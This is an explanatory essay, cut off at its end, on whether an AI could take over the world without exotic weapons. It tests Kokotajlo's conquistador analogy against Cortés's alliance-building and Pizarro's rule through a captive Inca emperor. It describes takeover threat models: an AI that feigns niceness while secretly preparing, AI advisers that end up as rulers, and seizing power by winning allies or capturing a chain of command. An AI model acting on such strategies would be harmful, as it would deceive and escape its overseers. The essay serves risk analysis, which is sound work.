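# Could an AI take over the world without exotic weapons? The evidence from small groups that seized power

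## The question and the assumption the historical cases dispute

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI gains control of human society and people cannot take it back. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how likely this is, and part of the disagreement is about how an AI could do it. Some accounts begin with an AI that invents weapons nobody can resist. Other writers think an AI could take over without such weapons, because small groups of people have gained control of empires and states many times their size with the ordinary weapons of their day.

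An AI is software running on computers that belong to somebody else. It has no army, territory or legal standing, and its owners can switch the machines off. In a short talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo said he had heard people conclude from this that an AI that appeared in a laboratory with very little money would need god-like intelligence or technology before it could be stronger than the rest of the world combined. He thinks this misunderstands how conquest works, and gives a few sixteenth-century Europeans as the counterexample.

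### Terms

A takeover means gaining control of a state, a region or the world in a way that the other parties can no longer reverse. Soldiers who hold a palace for a weekend and then surrender have not taken over. A takeover doesn't require violence. An AI whose orders people followed willingly would qualify if they were no longer able to stop. Holden Karnofsky uses a stricter standard in his Cold Takes blog post *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022). By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and he claims they could do so against the combined forces of the entire world. A takeover doesn't have to meet that standard, because the world's forces might never combine.

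Destroying a society is also different from ruling it. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be much harder, since a ruler may have to be safe from every existing and future attack. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes another danger, in which the people who build or control AI use it to seize economies, armies and governments, and become the rulers themselves. But a human takeover can turn into an AI takeover. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them. The side with advisers wins, and by the end the advisers have somehow become the real rulers.

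Exotic military technology means weapons far beyond those now in use. The usual example is the self-replicating nanobot, a microscopic machine that builds copies of itself. Better software for piloting drones or aiming anti-missile defences is not exotic, and neither are cyberattacks, intelligence analysis or propaganda. In his talk, Kokotajlo gave the example of a rifle with a camera that fires only when the shot will hit. Such a rifle might matter a great deal on a battlefield, but it is not exotic because it improves on an existing weapon.

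The third term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of this debate. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. This definition leaves the size of the advantage open, because anyone who came to dominate the world would have had a decisive strategic advantage, whether it took a thousandfold superiority or a slight edge and good timing. The advantage needed also depends on circumstances. As the EA Forum entry points out, a technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The current disagreement is therefore about how big the advantage has to be.

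### The total-strength assumption

One answer is that it has to be bigger than everything on the other side put together. Kokotajlo has said that he was responding to claims he had heard from various people, and he named two: Grace, who works on forecasting AI, and Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety. His summary of their view, with one unspoken step filled in, runs like this:

1. To take over the world, a single actor needs more power than the rest of the world combined.
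2. It can get there in only two ways. Either it starts out with a great deal of power, as China or the United States would, or it grows much faster than everyone else for a while.
3. An AI project does not start out as a great power. (This is the unspoken step.)
4. It could outgrow everyone only if an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI, happened in one place. That is unlikely, because the process would more probably be spread over many places.

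It follows that a takeover by one AI is unlikely. Most discussion of AI takeover has been about the fourth step, which concerns how fast AI will improve and how widely the gains will spread. Kokotajlo disputes the first. Around the end of 2021, in his later review of *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, he gave a cruder version of the argument that he calls the China Argument: China is far more capable than any single human and still can't take over the world, so an AI would have to be far more capable than the most powerful human. The inference works only if each side's power is fixed from the start and has to be used against all the others at once.

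His own model of takeover, from the 2020 talk, is "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you." The would-be ruler wins some battles and also offers people a better focal point than rival claimants do. A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. The would-be ruler doesn't have to defeat every rival at once, since each victory brings in allies for the next fight and some rivals come over without fighting. A commenter on the talk compared this to an epidemic, because once the advantage passes some threshold, the extent of the conquest depends more on how many people there are to conquer than on the size of the advantage.

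### Did Grace and Christiano hold it?

The summary is Kokotajlo's wording, which can be compared with a guest text Christiano wrote for Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book in the autumn of 2014. The text appears on her page about the fifth chapter. Christiano argued that new technologies typically do not give small groups a decisive strategic advantage. They spread through the whole world, or in wartime through a country or coalition. Unless a small group's lead is great enough to outweigh its size, it does further research more slowly than everyone else, and bigger groups overtake it. Anyone who expects AI to be different therefore has to explain why it is an unusual technology. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he called conceivable but unlikely.

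A reader objected that this asked too much. The reader suggested that a well-chosen fraction of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough, and that a project could steal what it did not produce. Christiano replied that even the 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Stealing would help the project only if it were better at stealing than everyone else. AI seemed to him better suited to productive work than to war, and he thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to plunder the world successfully. But he allowed that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in all-out conflict with a completely unprepared world, although he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared once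 human-level AI looked plausible. He also allowed that if some resource such as AI research suddenly became far more important, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

When a reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs, Grace found this plausible but noted that the country was already a large fraction of the world, and that any small group involved would have struggled to do the same. She also gave a reason to doubt total strength as a measure. All the copies of an AI together might outperform the rest of humanity and still take over nothing, because different owners might control different copies.

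So neither of them stated the first premise without qualification in that exchange. Christiano came close, and the part of Kokotajlo's summary about growth fairly describes Christiano's reasoning. But Christiano was describing what typically happens, and he named conditions under which it might not. Kokotajlo was reporting what people had told him, though, and they may have put it more strongly in conversation.

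Bostrom uses the same standard. According to *Superintelligence 8*, Grace's notes on the following chapter, he lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control, including strategising, social manipulation and hacking. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. In his takeover scenario, researchers build a system that helps to improve itself, which sets off an intelligence explosion. The system then prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, and finally acts in the open. It therefore gains its strength before it seizes power, whereas in Kokotajlo's model much of the strength comes during the seizure.

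### Where the reply came from

The Spanish conquests entered this debate in the comments of that same reading group, where a reader posting as JoshuaFox offered them as an example of decisive strategic advantage. JoshuaFox argued that a few hundred men had conquered a large empire without reinforcement from the Old World, and that this was no fluke because Cortés and Pizarro had each done it. Others objected at once. One pointed to hostage-taking and the diseases the Spaniards carried. Another said the conquerors numbered far more than a few hundred because many local rebels had joined them. Years later, Kokotajlo answered in the same thread that an AI would have local help too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI as strategic adviser to one of them.

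Kokotajlo made the full case in his post of 29 February 2020, published by AI Impacts, a research group. He had forgotten JoshuaFox's comment by then, but later added a note that the basic idea probably came from it. Grace gave him feedback on the draft. The post compares Hernán Cortés, who conquered in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro, who conquered in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He concludes from these cases that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even if it has a minuscule share of the world's resources, has only somewhat better technology and cunning, knows little about the place, and is divided by internal quarrels.

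He wrote that he was not a historian, had not studied the cases in detail, and considered them suggestive but not proof of anything about AI. He had not heard of Afonso until the morning he began writing. When readers argued that disease was a major reason the takeovers succeeded, he added a caveat limiting the lesson to "times of chaos & disruption". He then read three long histories and withdrew the caveat in a second edit. This was his own judgment, and it doesn't establish what historians think of the causes. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, links to the post, as does an essay from March 2026.

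### The argument in four steps

Stripped down, the reply to the total-strength assumption goes as follows:

1. Small groups have taken over much larger societies.
2. Their advantages over those societies were modest.
3. An AI could have advantages that are comparable or larger.
4. So an AI takeover does not require exotic military technology.

These steps need different kinds of support. The first is a matter of historical record, but it depends on who counts as the group. Cortés landed with about 500 men and Pizarro arrived with 168, and neither completed his conquest with those men alone. The record has to show how many people started, how many were fighting by the end, and which of them held power afterwards. If the local allies were the real victors, or would have won anyway, the case is much weaker evidence.

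The second step needs an explanation of why the small side won, and a list of weapons isn't enough. The explanation has to separate the effects of skill, luck and disease. Kokotajlo imagines that Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it expertly, and left. He doubts that they would have taken Mexico, and infers that something besides technology mattered. He suggests that it was strategic and diplomatic cunning learned through experience, but calls this a non-expert guess. He adds that if the conquerors had no such edge, his conclusion is even stronger, because they won with less. That holds only if nothing else, such as an epidemic, made up for the missing edge.

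Historical cases cannot establish the third step because it is about machines. Kokotajlo's argument requires only an AI about as cunning relative to its opponents as the conquistadors were relative to theirs. He concedes that it would have no experience of taking over worlds, but supposes that intelligence might make up for that. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, doubts the link between intelligence and power. Bostrom had argued that a small gain in brain size brought humans their spectacular power. Davis answered that the much larger gains before humans appeared had brought no comparable power. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse. It would help to measure what AI systems can do in persuasion, planning and hacking, preferably against people who are on their guard.

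The last step is an analogy and does not strictly follow from the first three. Nobody has ever taken over the whole world, so every precedent is on a smaller scale, and every successful conqueror had a physical body. Anyone who accepts the conclusion has to believe that whatever brought those groups to power would also work for software, and on a larger scale.

### Possible and likely

How much the cases prove depends on which claim they are used to test. The claim that whoever takes over must first be stronger than everyone else combined is universal, so one well-attested exception refutes it, at least for regions. Christiano claimed that small groups typically fail to get a decisive advantage, and several exceptions need not weaken that claim much. Kokotajlo states a similarly limited conclusion, that takeover by a small AI, in mildly favourable circumstances, is less implausible than people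 sometimes think.

Showing that such a takeover is likely would require a count of attempts, including failures. Judging the odds from famous successes alone creates a selection effect, because the failures go uncounted. Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked. He argues that three such conquerors from one corner of Europe within a few decades can hardly be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success. Asked about failed conquistadors after the 2020 talk, he guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something like it. He said this very nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. He didn't know how many had failed in the rest of the world. If his guess is right, two of between eight and fourteen expeditions succeeded. But most of the lost parties never found an empire to attack,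 so they may not belong in the count, and excluding them makes the success rate much higher.

One of Kokotajlo's own examples shows the gap between the two claims. To show that the question matters, he cites a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. As Kokotajlo describes it, Carlsmith gives misaligned AI a 40% chance of taking over the world, even given that it has already escaped, sought power and done at least a trillion dollars of damage. Kokotajlo thinks that figure is low. But someone who gives a 40% chance already accepts that a takeover is possible, and three conquests chosen because they succeeded are weak evidence for changing the estimate much.

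## Growing a small force by winning allies: Cortés in Mexico

The Aztec Empire was an alliance of three city-states that took tribute from several million people in central Mexico. Its capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake. Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast in April 1519, and his men captured the last emperor in August 1521. For much of that time Cortés was also rebelling against Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba. Velázquez had appointed him to lead the expedition and then changed his mind, but Cortés sailed anyway. According to the reference article *The Conquest of the Americas (Fifteenth and Sixteenth Centuries)*, he founded the town of Vera Cruz and had its council elect him commander, which put him directly under the Spanish crown rather than Velázquez.

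Much of the story comes from Cortés's letters to the emperor Charles V. He was explaining his own mutiny to the one man who could excuse it, so he had good reason to exaggerate the enemy's numbers and to describe his allies as obedient subjects. In *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico*, the anthropologist Ross Hassig (2016) compared the letters with other Spanish and indigenous accounts. The figures below are Hassig's, except for the muster of December 1520, which is Cortés's own count from his third letter in Francis MacNutt's edition, *Letters of Cortes* (1908).

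| Date | Spaniards | Local allies with them |
|---|---|---|
| April 1519, landing | about 450 | none yet |
| August 1519, march inland | about 300 | 40–50 warriors, 200 porters |
| May 1520, march against Narváez | 266, with 80 left in the capital | none on the march |
| June 1520, return to the capital | about 1,300 | 2,000 |
| July 1520, after the flight | fewer than 500 | not counted |
| December 1520, muster at Tlaxcala | 590 | not counted |
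| May 1521, start of the siege | about 600 in three land armies | 60,000–75,000 |

### From the landing to the siege

Cortés's first allies were the Totonacs of the coast, who resented Aztec rule. In *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V* (1520), he claimed that their province held 50,000 warriors, all now loyal to Spain. About one in a thousand of them marched inland with him, but the Totonacs' advice mattered more than their soldiers. People loyal to the emperor Moctezuma offered to lead Cortés around the territory of Tlaxcala, an independent state at war with the Aztecs. The Totonacs told him that the offer was a trap and that the Tlaxcalans would be his friends. Cortés believed them and went through Tlaxcala, where the Tlaxcalans attacked him.

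Cortés reported fighting more than 100,000 men in one battle and more than 149,000 in another, and said his force was unhurt in the first. Hassig describes something much closer to a defeat. After days of fighting in September 1519, the Spaniards had lost over 45 men and nearly run out of food. The Tlaxcalan forces were also relatively small, because most men were busy in the fields at that time of year. If the Tlaxcalans had kept fighting, attrition alone would have defeated the Spaniards.

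Instead, Tlaxcala made peace. Cortés presented this as a surrender in which nobles asked to become vassals of the emperor. Hassig thinks the alliance was "undoubtedly a Tlaxcaltec initiative". Tlaxcala was losing a long war against the Aztecs, and both sides fought with the same weapons in the same formations, so neither could easily break the other's line. Spanish guns and crossbows could open a gap, and Tlaxcala had enough men to exploit it, which the Spaniards lacked.

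Cortés understood that these quarrels were useful to him. While he was still in camp, Moctezuma's envoys warned him not to trust the Tlaxcalans, and the Tlaxcalans warned him not to trust the envoys. He told Charles V that this discord pleased him and quoted the Gospel: "Every kingdom divided against itself shall be rendered desolate." He thanked each side in private and let each believe that it was the one he preferred.

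In October Cortés entered Cholula, a nearby city that had gone over to the Aztecs, and massacred its king and hundreds of nobles. He said they had been plotting to kill him. Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans, who had allied with Cortés only weeks earlier, probably put him up to it to test his loyalty and to win back a city that used to be their ally.

On 8 November the Spaniards walked into Tenochtitlan unopposed. According to HistoryNet, 2,000 Tlaxcalan warriors, porters, guides and cooks came with them. Six days later Cortés took Moctezuma prisoner and gave orders through him for the next eight months.

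In April 1520 Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Velázquez had sent to bring Cortés back, landed with a larger Spanish force. Cortés met him with 266 men and won, mostly through bribes and treachery in Hassig's view. He then took over the beaten army, and no other step in the campaign gained him so many Spaniards so easily. Judging by the totals, this added about a thousand men, roughly four times the number he had brought to the fight.

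While Cortés was away from Tenochtitlan, his deputy Pedro de Alvarado slaughtered unarmed Aztecs at a religious festival, and the city rose against the garrison. Cortés marched back in and was trapped. On the night of 30 June he fought his way out, losing over 860 Spaniards and all his cannon.

Cortés now had about as many men as he had landed with, and all of them were wounded. Tlaxcala took in the survivors on 11 July and reaffirmed its alliance with him, and he began again from there. He attacked nearby Aztec allies while their men were working the fields. He gained reinforcements from passing ships, including a captain with about 120 men who had been bound for another part of the coast. Smallpox was killing rulers on every side, and according to Cortés's third letter, the people of Cholula asked him to help appoint successors to their dead lords. The Tlaxcalans asked him to recognise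 a boy of twelve or thirteen as heir to their leading noble.

Cortés gained his next base through a family dispute over the throne of Texcoco, the empire's second city. One of his allies, Ixtlilxochitl, claimed the throne. When the army arrived, the reigning king fled to Tenochtitlan and left Texcoco open to them. Cortés wrote that more than 8,000 local people a day then worked for fifty days on a canal so that he could launch thirteen small warships on the lake.

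The fighting that spring went less well. Hassig counts three campaigns around the lakes between January and April, each ending in a retreat from a large town. Cortés burned one of these towns, Xochimilco, as he withdrew. Yet a few weeks into the siege, he reported, the town's people came to offer him their service and apologised for taking so long (*Cortés Wins New Indian Allies and Strategizes How Best to Deploy the Brigantines*, 2004). Some Otomi villages joined him at the same time.

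The siege lasted from 22 May to 13 August 1521, and the number of allied fighters rose and fell depending on how well it was going. At the end of June the defenders killed over a dozen Spaniards and captured 68, according to the historian Matthew Restall in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021). They executed the captives on top of the main temple. Cortés admitted to losing 35 or 40 Spaniards and more than a thousand allies, in an extract titled *Mexicas Sacrifice Spaniards* (2004). Tens of thousands of allied fighters then went home. The allies returned in large numbers in July, when hunger and disease had forced the defenders back into one district.

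### How firm are the numbers?

Estimates of the Spanish force agree fairly well. For the landing, Kokotajlo gives about 500 men and Hassig gives 450. For the siege, Kokotajlo and Restall both give about 1,000 Spaniards, and New World Encyclopedia's *Battle of Tenochtitlan* gives 900 to 1,300 infantry plus some 90 horsemen. Hassig's siege figure of 600 covers only the three land armies, not the men on the ships.

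Estimates of the number of allies vary much more. Hassig's figures for the armies add up to between 60,000 and 75,000. Cortés put the allies at more than 80,000 in a single assault, in a passage reproduced in the American Historical Association's *Spaniards Assault Tenochtitlan*. Kokotajlo's range is 80,000 to 200,000. Hassig and Restall both say that Spaniards made up no more than about 1% of the besiegers. With a thousand Spaniards, that implies at least 100,000 allies. Because so many people came and went, a range of 60,000 to 200,000 is probably the best the evidence allows. By any of these estimates, Cortés's side grew more than a hundredfold in two years, almost entirely through allies.

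### Conquest as a diplomatic process

Kokotajlo's model, in which a conqueror gains followers by winning battles and offering a better focal point, fits this sequence in several ways. In the discussion under his talk, he pointed out that about 98% of Cortés's army were native allies, and that Cortés sent native armies against neighbouring empires as soon as the Aztecs fell.

Cortés served as a focal point for opposition to the Aztecs. Many of the peoples around Tenochtitlan disliked its rule, but each had to worry about rebelling alone. They were also rivals, so a Texcocan prince had little reason to take orders from a Tlaxcalan lord. Cortés was a foreigner who had already fought the Aztecs, so each could join him expecting the others to join too. The best evidence that people had begun to treat him this way is that they asked him to settle successions, although he is the source for these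 requests and they flatter him. Xochimilco's change of sides also fits, as do the fighters who left in June and came back in July, since they were watching to see who would win.

Tlaxcala supported Cortés even when he was losing. It allied with him in September 1519, when he was close to destruction, and stood by him in July 1520, just after he had lost more than half his men. If it had only been following the winner, it would have let him die both times. In the discussion of the talk, one participant cited Restall for a different explanation, that mutually hostile peoples were looking for allies against one another, and above all against the strongest power in the region. Another concluded that a newcomer can find local support early in a war, which is different from each conquest making the next one easier.

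In Mexico, people allied with the Spaniards both because they were winning and because they offered a counterweight to the strongest power. Success should keep attracting allies as a conqueror grows, but support from those who want a counterweight should disappear once the conqueror is the strongest power. If Tlaxcala had wanted a counterweight to whichever power was strongest, the Spaniards should have faced a coalition of their former allies soon after August 1521. Kokotajlo's model needs some explanation of why they didn't.

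### An illustration of the growth

Some invented numbers show how quickly a force can grow in this way. Suppose that it meets a series of rivals, each twice its own size at the time. In every round it loses 10% of its people and wins over 40% of the rival's. Its size after the round is then

0.9 + (0.4 × 2) = 1.7 times what it was before.

After ten rounds the force has grown by a factor of 1.7¹⁰, or about 202, from 500 people to roughly 100,000. The ten rivals total about 287,000 people, so if they had united at the start, they would have outnumbered the force by more than 570 to one. Because the force faces them one at a time, the odds are never worse than two to one. A group can therefore take over without ever being stronger than everyone else combined.

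The force's growth depends almost entirely on what share of the defeated change sides. If it wins over 10% of each rival instead of 40%, a force of 500 grows to only about 1,300 in ten rounds. At 5%, recruits only replace losses, so the force does not grow.

The risk also accumulates. If the force has a 90% chance of surviving each round, its chance of surviving all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 80% per round, it falls to about 11%. Cortés came close to losing everything at least twice, against Tlaxcala and on the night he fled the capital, so his success doesn't show that his plan was safe.

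Cortés's real growth was much less regular than this. A single alliance gave him access to tens of thousands of warriors, and in one night he lost nearly all the Spaniards he had gained since landing. Historians of the conquest also dispute the arithmetic's assumption that the people who joined him were part of his force.

### Whose war was it?

Crediting the conquest to the Spaniards, who made up 1% of the army, leaves out everyone else who fought. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Restall argued that indigenous people pursued their own political aims throughout. The Publishers Weekly reviewer took this to mean that the conquest was "in many respects a civil war between natives." In a 2021 article, Restall adds that most of the besiegers had been Aztec subjects. Some came from Texcoco, one of the three cities that ran the empire, so a good part of the attacking army was Aztec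 by any reasonable definition. He calls the siege a Mexican tragedy and denies that it was a Spanish military action against the empire.

In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo uses excavations and indigenous manuscripts to reach a similar judgment. He thinks the invasion would have been impossible without native allies and that the Tlaxcalans were the most important of them. They supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country, food, and a place to retreat to. This is no longer a bold view. A reviewer in Times Higher Education (*Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, 2004) complained that Restall sometimes set up straw men and that earlier historians had already debunked most of the myths.

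Hassig goes further. He thinks that when large armies took the field, their own leaders probably directed them, rather than Cortés. The timing of the army's return to the lakes supports him. It had to wait for the local war season, which began in December, because farmers were not free to fight before then.

An episode in Cortés's third letter shows that local people could use Spaniards in their own wars without his involvement. He had sent two men to Chinantla, a province outside the empire, and lost touch with them for almost a year. The people there would not let them leave. They made one of the men their captain, took him to war against their neighbours, and won most of the time.

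On this reading, Tlaxcala was an established state that in effect hired a few hundred foreign specialists to help it win a war it was already fighting, and the case tells us very little about small groups. But Hassig's own evidence doesn't quite support that conclusion. By April 1521 the war season was over, and the allies needed to go home and plant. Continuing the war was a heavy burden for them but almost none for the Spaniards. Cortés also knew that the hurricane season would soon stop the ships that brought his gunpowder, so a pause in April would delay him until about the following January. Hassig thinks Cortés kept this from his allies and held them in the field with promises, enticements and threats. When the Tlaxcalan leader Xicotencatl left for home, probably to see to the planting, Cortés had him hanged as a deserter.

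Cortés hanged one of his allies' commanders and kept his position, which a hired specialist could not have done. He could not have ordered the allied armies to do whatever he liked, but he got them to stay and fight when he needed them, partly because he knew something they didn't. Each side was using the other, and by the summer of 1521 the allies were taking most of the losses.

### How the Spaniards came to rule

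When Tenochtitlan fell on 13 August 1521, it was still not obvious who had won. The empire had collapsed, and Restall thinks Texcoco and Tlaxcala were best placed to take over the region. A thousand Spaniards were very far from controlling Mexico. Judged by the situation that day, the war would most naturally be read as an indigenous victory.

Carballo attributes what came next to the partners' different ideas of what they had agreed to. A victorious city in central Mexico expected to dominate and tax its neighbours, but left their politics, religion and economy alone. The allies assumed that a war won alongside the Spaniards would end in a similar arrangement, but Spain was building an empire that it ruled directly. According to Kokotajlo, the Spanish later broke the treaties they had signed with their allies and asserted control over the whole region.

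No coalition formed against the Spaniards partly because there was little to resist in the first years. As participants in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk pointed out, the Spaniards left local rulers in place, worked through them, and took over the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. For provinces that the Aztecs had conquered earlier, this meant exchanging one distant ruler for another. Tlaxcala got better treatment than most. It kept some self-government as a recognised "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century, sent soldiers on Spanish campaigns as far away as Central America, and lobbied the king in Spain to protect its privileges. By then its best strategy was to emphasise how loyal it had always been. The *Historia de Tlaxcala*, compiled for Philip II, has a picture of local people bringing food to Cortés at a place where other sources record fighting.

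After the capital fell in August 1521, Spanish captains went on fighting in and around the former empire for another 26 years, with troops who were still mostly indigenous. Restall dates the conquest from 1517 to 1547. Two years after invading, Cortés ruled little beyond the ruins of the capital, though Kokotajlo wrote that he ruled Mexico by then. Nobody can say exactly when Spanish control became irreversible, but August 1521 is too early. For several years afterwards, the allies could probably still have thrown the Spaniards out if enough of them had seen the need and agreed to act together.

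They would also have had to deal with the men and supplies arriving by ship. Hassig finds that Cortés's Spanish force more than doubled in the months before the siege, and that ships replaced the gunpowder and weapons he had lost. Without the ships, he could not have mounted the final assault. This counts against Kokotajlo's claim that the conquest was more or less complete without support from home, although Spain never sent a national army and the largest force to arrive had come to arrest Cortés. Newcomers kept arriving after the victory, and the allies had no comparable supply of people from outside.

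In 1521 a few hundred Spaniards were the junior partners in a very large coalition, but a generation later Spaniards governed its other members. Kokotajlo's argument depends on that later outcome, since he imagines AI advisers who end up ruling the people they helped to win. The outcome shows that the eventual ruler need not have been the strongest party at any point in the war. It is much weaker evidence that a few hundred people can take power by themselves, because the Spaniards had a state behind them.

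That state ended up with the power, rather than the men who had landed in 1519. Charles V made Cortés governor in 1522. Cortés soon left for Honduras to put down a rebellious subordinate, and when he came back in 1526, others were running the government. He sailed to Spain to ask to be made viceroy, but Charles gave him titles and land instead. Antonio de Mendoza, who became viceroy, refused to let him lead an expedition to the north. Cortés died in Spain in 1547.

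## Taking over an existing chain of command: Pizarro in Peru and Clive in Bengal

Cortés built most of his army out of allies, and each group had to decide to join him. In a society with a strong central ruler, soldiers and officials are used to obeying whoever is above them, so someone who controls the ruler can sometimes direct them all without winning over each group separately. Controlling the commander the ruler relies on may also be enough, because that commander can order the ruler's soldiers not to fight. Francisco Pizarro captured a ruler in Peru, and Robert Clive made a deal with a commander in Bengal.

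The Inca Empire suited this method well. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* describes four regions divided into eighty provinces and twice as many districts, with officials at every level passing orders along a network of roads. According to HistoryNet, the army called up farmers and herders in units of 10, 100 and 1,000. A farmer in one of these units dealt mainly with his own officer, so he could carry out a Spaniard's wishes without having seen a Spaniard or accepted one as his ruler.

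### The ambush at Cajamarca

The Inca ruler Huayna Capac died in 1525, and two of his sons fought to succeed him. EBSCO's *Pizarro Conquers the Incas in Peru* places Huáscar's support in the capital, Cuzco, and Atahualpa's in Quito, a recent addition to the empire. Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro marched inland in late 1532. Pizarro's brother Hernando counted 60 horsemen and 90 foot soldiers in the Spanish force in his report to Spanish judges, *Letter to the Royal Audience of Santo Domingo* (1533). Kokotajlo gives a slightly higher total of 168 men.

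Atahualpa was camped outside the town of Cajamarca with some 40,000 men. He knew the Spaniards were coming and let them come, although Inca troops could easily have stopped them in the mountain passes, as Hernando admitted. Pizarro sent messages promising friendship and help against Atahualpa's enemies, and told one envoy that he was only crossing the country to find another sea.

According to Macmillan, Atahualpa for his part planned to lure the Spaniards into a trap, take their horses and ablest men for his army, and execute the rest. One of his captains had told him that 200 men could defeat all the Spaniards. When Hernando boasted that ten horsemen could subdue any rebels, Atahualpa "smiled like a man who did not think so much of us."

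On 16 November Atahualpa entered the town square and left his armed troops outside. Hernando Pizarro estimated Atahualpa's escort at 5,000 or 6,000 people, who carried only slings, stones and small darts hidden under their shirts. The Spaniards were waiting in the surrounding buildings. A friar showed Atahualpa a religious book, and he threw it on the ground. The Spaniards then fired their cannon, charged, killed the nobles around his litter and took him alive. By Spanish estimates about 2,000 people died in half an hour, none of them Spanish.

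The army outside did not fight. Hernando attributed this to nightfall, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the camp was still full of people the next morning, when Pizarro told them to go home. Kokotajlo suggests that Atahualpa's forces found the strange weapons confusing and frightening, and did not want to risk his life by attacking.

### Ruling through a prisoner

Atahualpa ruled from captivity for about eight months. He offered to fill a room with gold in return for his safety, and porters began bringing it from across the empire. He told his captors that nobody in the land would move without his permission.

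Hernando saw how far this was true when he set out with about thirty men to hurry the treasure along. At the town of Jauja he found Atahualpa's chief general, Chalcuchima, with an army that a member of an earlier Spanish party had estimated at 35,000. Chalcuchima did not want to leave, but Hernando insisted, and the general went with him to Cajamarca. Three other Spaniards travelled to Cuzco to take formal possession of it and returned with more gold, though Pizarro's men could not have fought their way there or to Jauja.

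But Atahualpa still had aims of his own. While a prisoner, he ordered his people to kill Huáscar, and they did. Hernando thought Atahualpa feared that Pizarro would put Huáscar on the throne. The killing also helped Pizarro in the long run, because it removed the one man who could have led the empire without Spanish backing.

The Spaniards could not tell what other orders their prisoner was sending. On the road Hernando met 5,000 armed men who were supposedly going to subdue a rebel chief, and he later concluded that they had assembled to kill the Spaniards. In 1533 Pizarro accused Atahualpa of raising an army against him and executed him. Hernando, who had already left for Spain, repeated the accusation as fact, but Macmillan calls the charges trumped up. By then Pizarro needed his prisoner less, because much of the gold had arrived and ships had brought about 150 more Spaniards and 84 horses.

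In the first months after he captured Atahualpa, Pizarro needed the Inca chain of command intact. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an online essay about AI risk written with extensive help from AI, claims instead that he "rapidly dismantled command structures" that held millions of people together. But if officials had stopped obeying Atahualpa on the day of his capture, the gold would not have come, and Inca soldiers would have had less reason to hold back. A captive's authority can fail quickly. In Macmillan's account, Moctezuma's crumbled after Cortés took him hostage.

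### Manco Inca's revolt

Pizarro next gave the throne to a brother and enemy of Atahualpa, but the new emperor soon died too. According to Real Academia de la Historia's *Manco Inca Yupanqui*, Pizarro then recognised another of Huayna Capac's sons, Manco Inca, as emperor in return for an alliance against Quisquis, one of Atahualpa's generals. Quisquis was still fighting, and with Atahualpa dead he no longer had to worry about the Spanish harming their hostage.

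The Spaniards occupied Cuzco in 1533 and governed through Manco. He quarrelled with them, especially with Hernando, who had returned from Spain and jailed him on suspicion of plotting. Manco got out of the city by promising to fetch buried treasure. HistoryNet estimates that he then gathered between 100,000 and 200,000 warriors. Neither the Spaniards nor their native spies realised how large the rebellion was until troops filled the hills.

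Manco could raise this army because people accepted him as emperor, which was also why Pizarro had found him useful. A basic problem with ruling through a puppet is that people must obey him for him to pass on orders, and he can then give orders of his own.

There were 196 Spaniards in Cuzco, with about 500 native allies and a handful of African and Morisco slaves. According to HistoryNet, an attack while 70 of the Spanish horsemen were away searching for Manco would probably have overwhelmed the 126 men left in the city. But Manco wanted every contingent in place first. He had fought alongside the Spaniards against Quisquis and knew what their cavalry could do. When he attacked on 6 May 1536, his men set fire to the roofs and trapped the Spaniards around the main square. The Spaniards broke out and captured the fortress above the city after a long fight that began with a night assault.

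Kokotajlo says that Manco's forces destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. *The Siege of Cusco in 1536-7* (Cartwright, 2022) recounts that the city held out until help came from across the Americas. Much of the help was already in Peru. According to *La rebelion de Manco Inka* (Martínez, 2020), the Spaniards contained the revolt with the aid of the Wanka and Cañari peoples and part of the Inca elite, led by Paullu Inka. Manco therefore never had the support of the whole old hierarchy.

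He retreated to the mountainous region of Vilcabamba, where an assassin killed him around 1544. Resistance continued after his death. In 1572 the Spaniards captured and executed his last living son, Tupac Amaru. According to *Vilcabamba and the Fall of the Inca Empire*, this ended organised opposition to Spanish rule.

Pizarro captured the emperor in an afternoon, but the Spaniards needed forty years to gain complete control. The Incas could still have reversed the capture at Cajamarca, so it was not yet a takeover. It gave Pizarro several months in which almost nobody attacked him, and he used them to gain money, men and allies. After that, his position looked much more like Cortés's.

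### Clive's agreement with Mir Jafar

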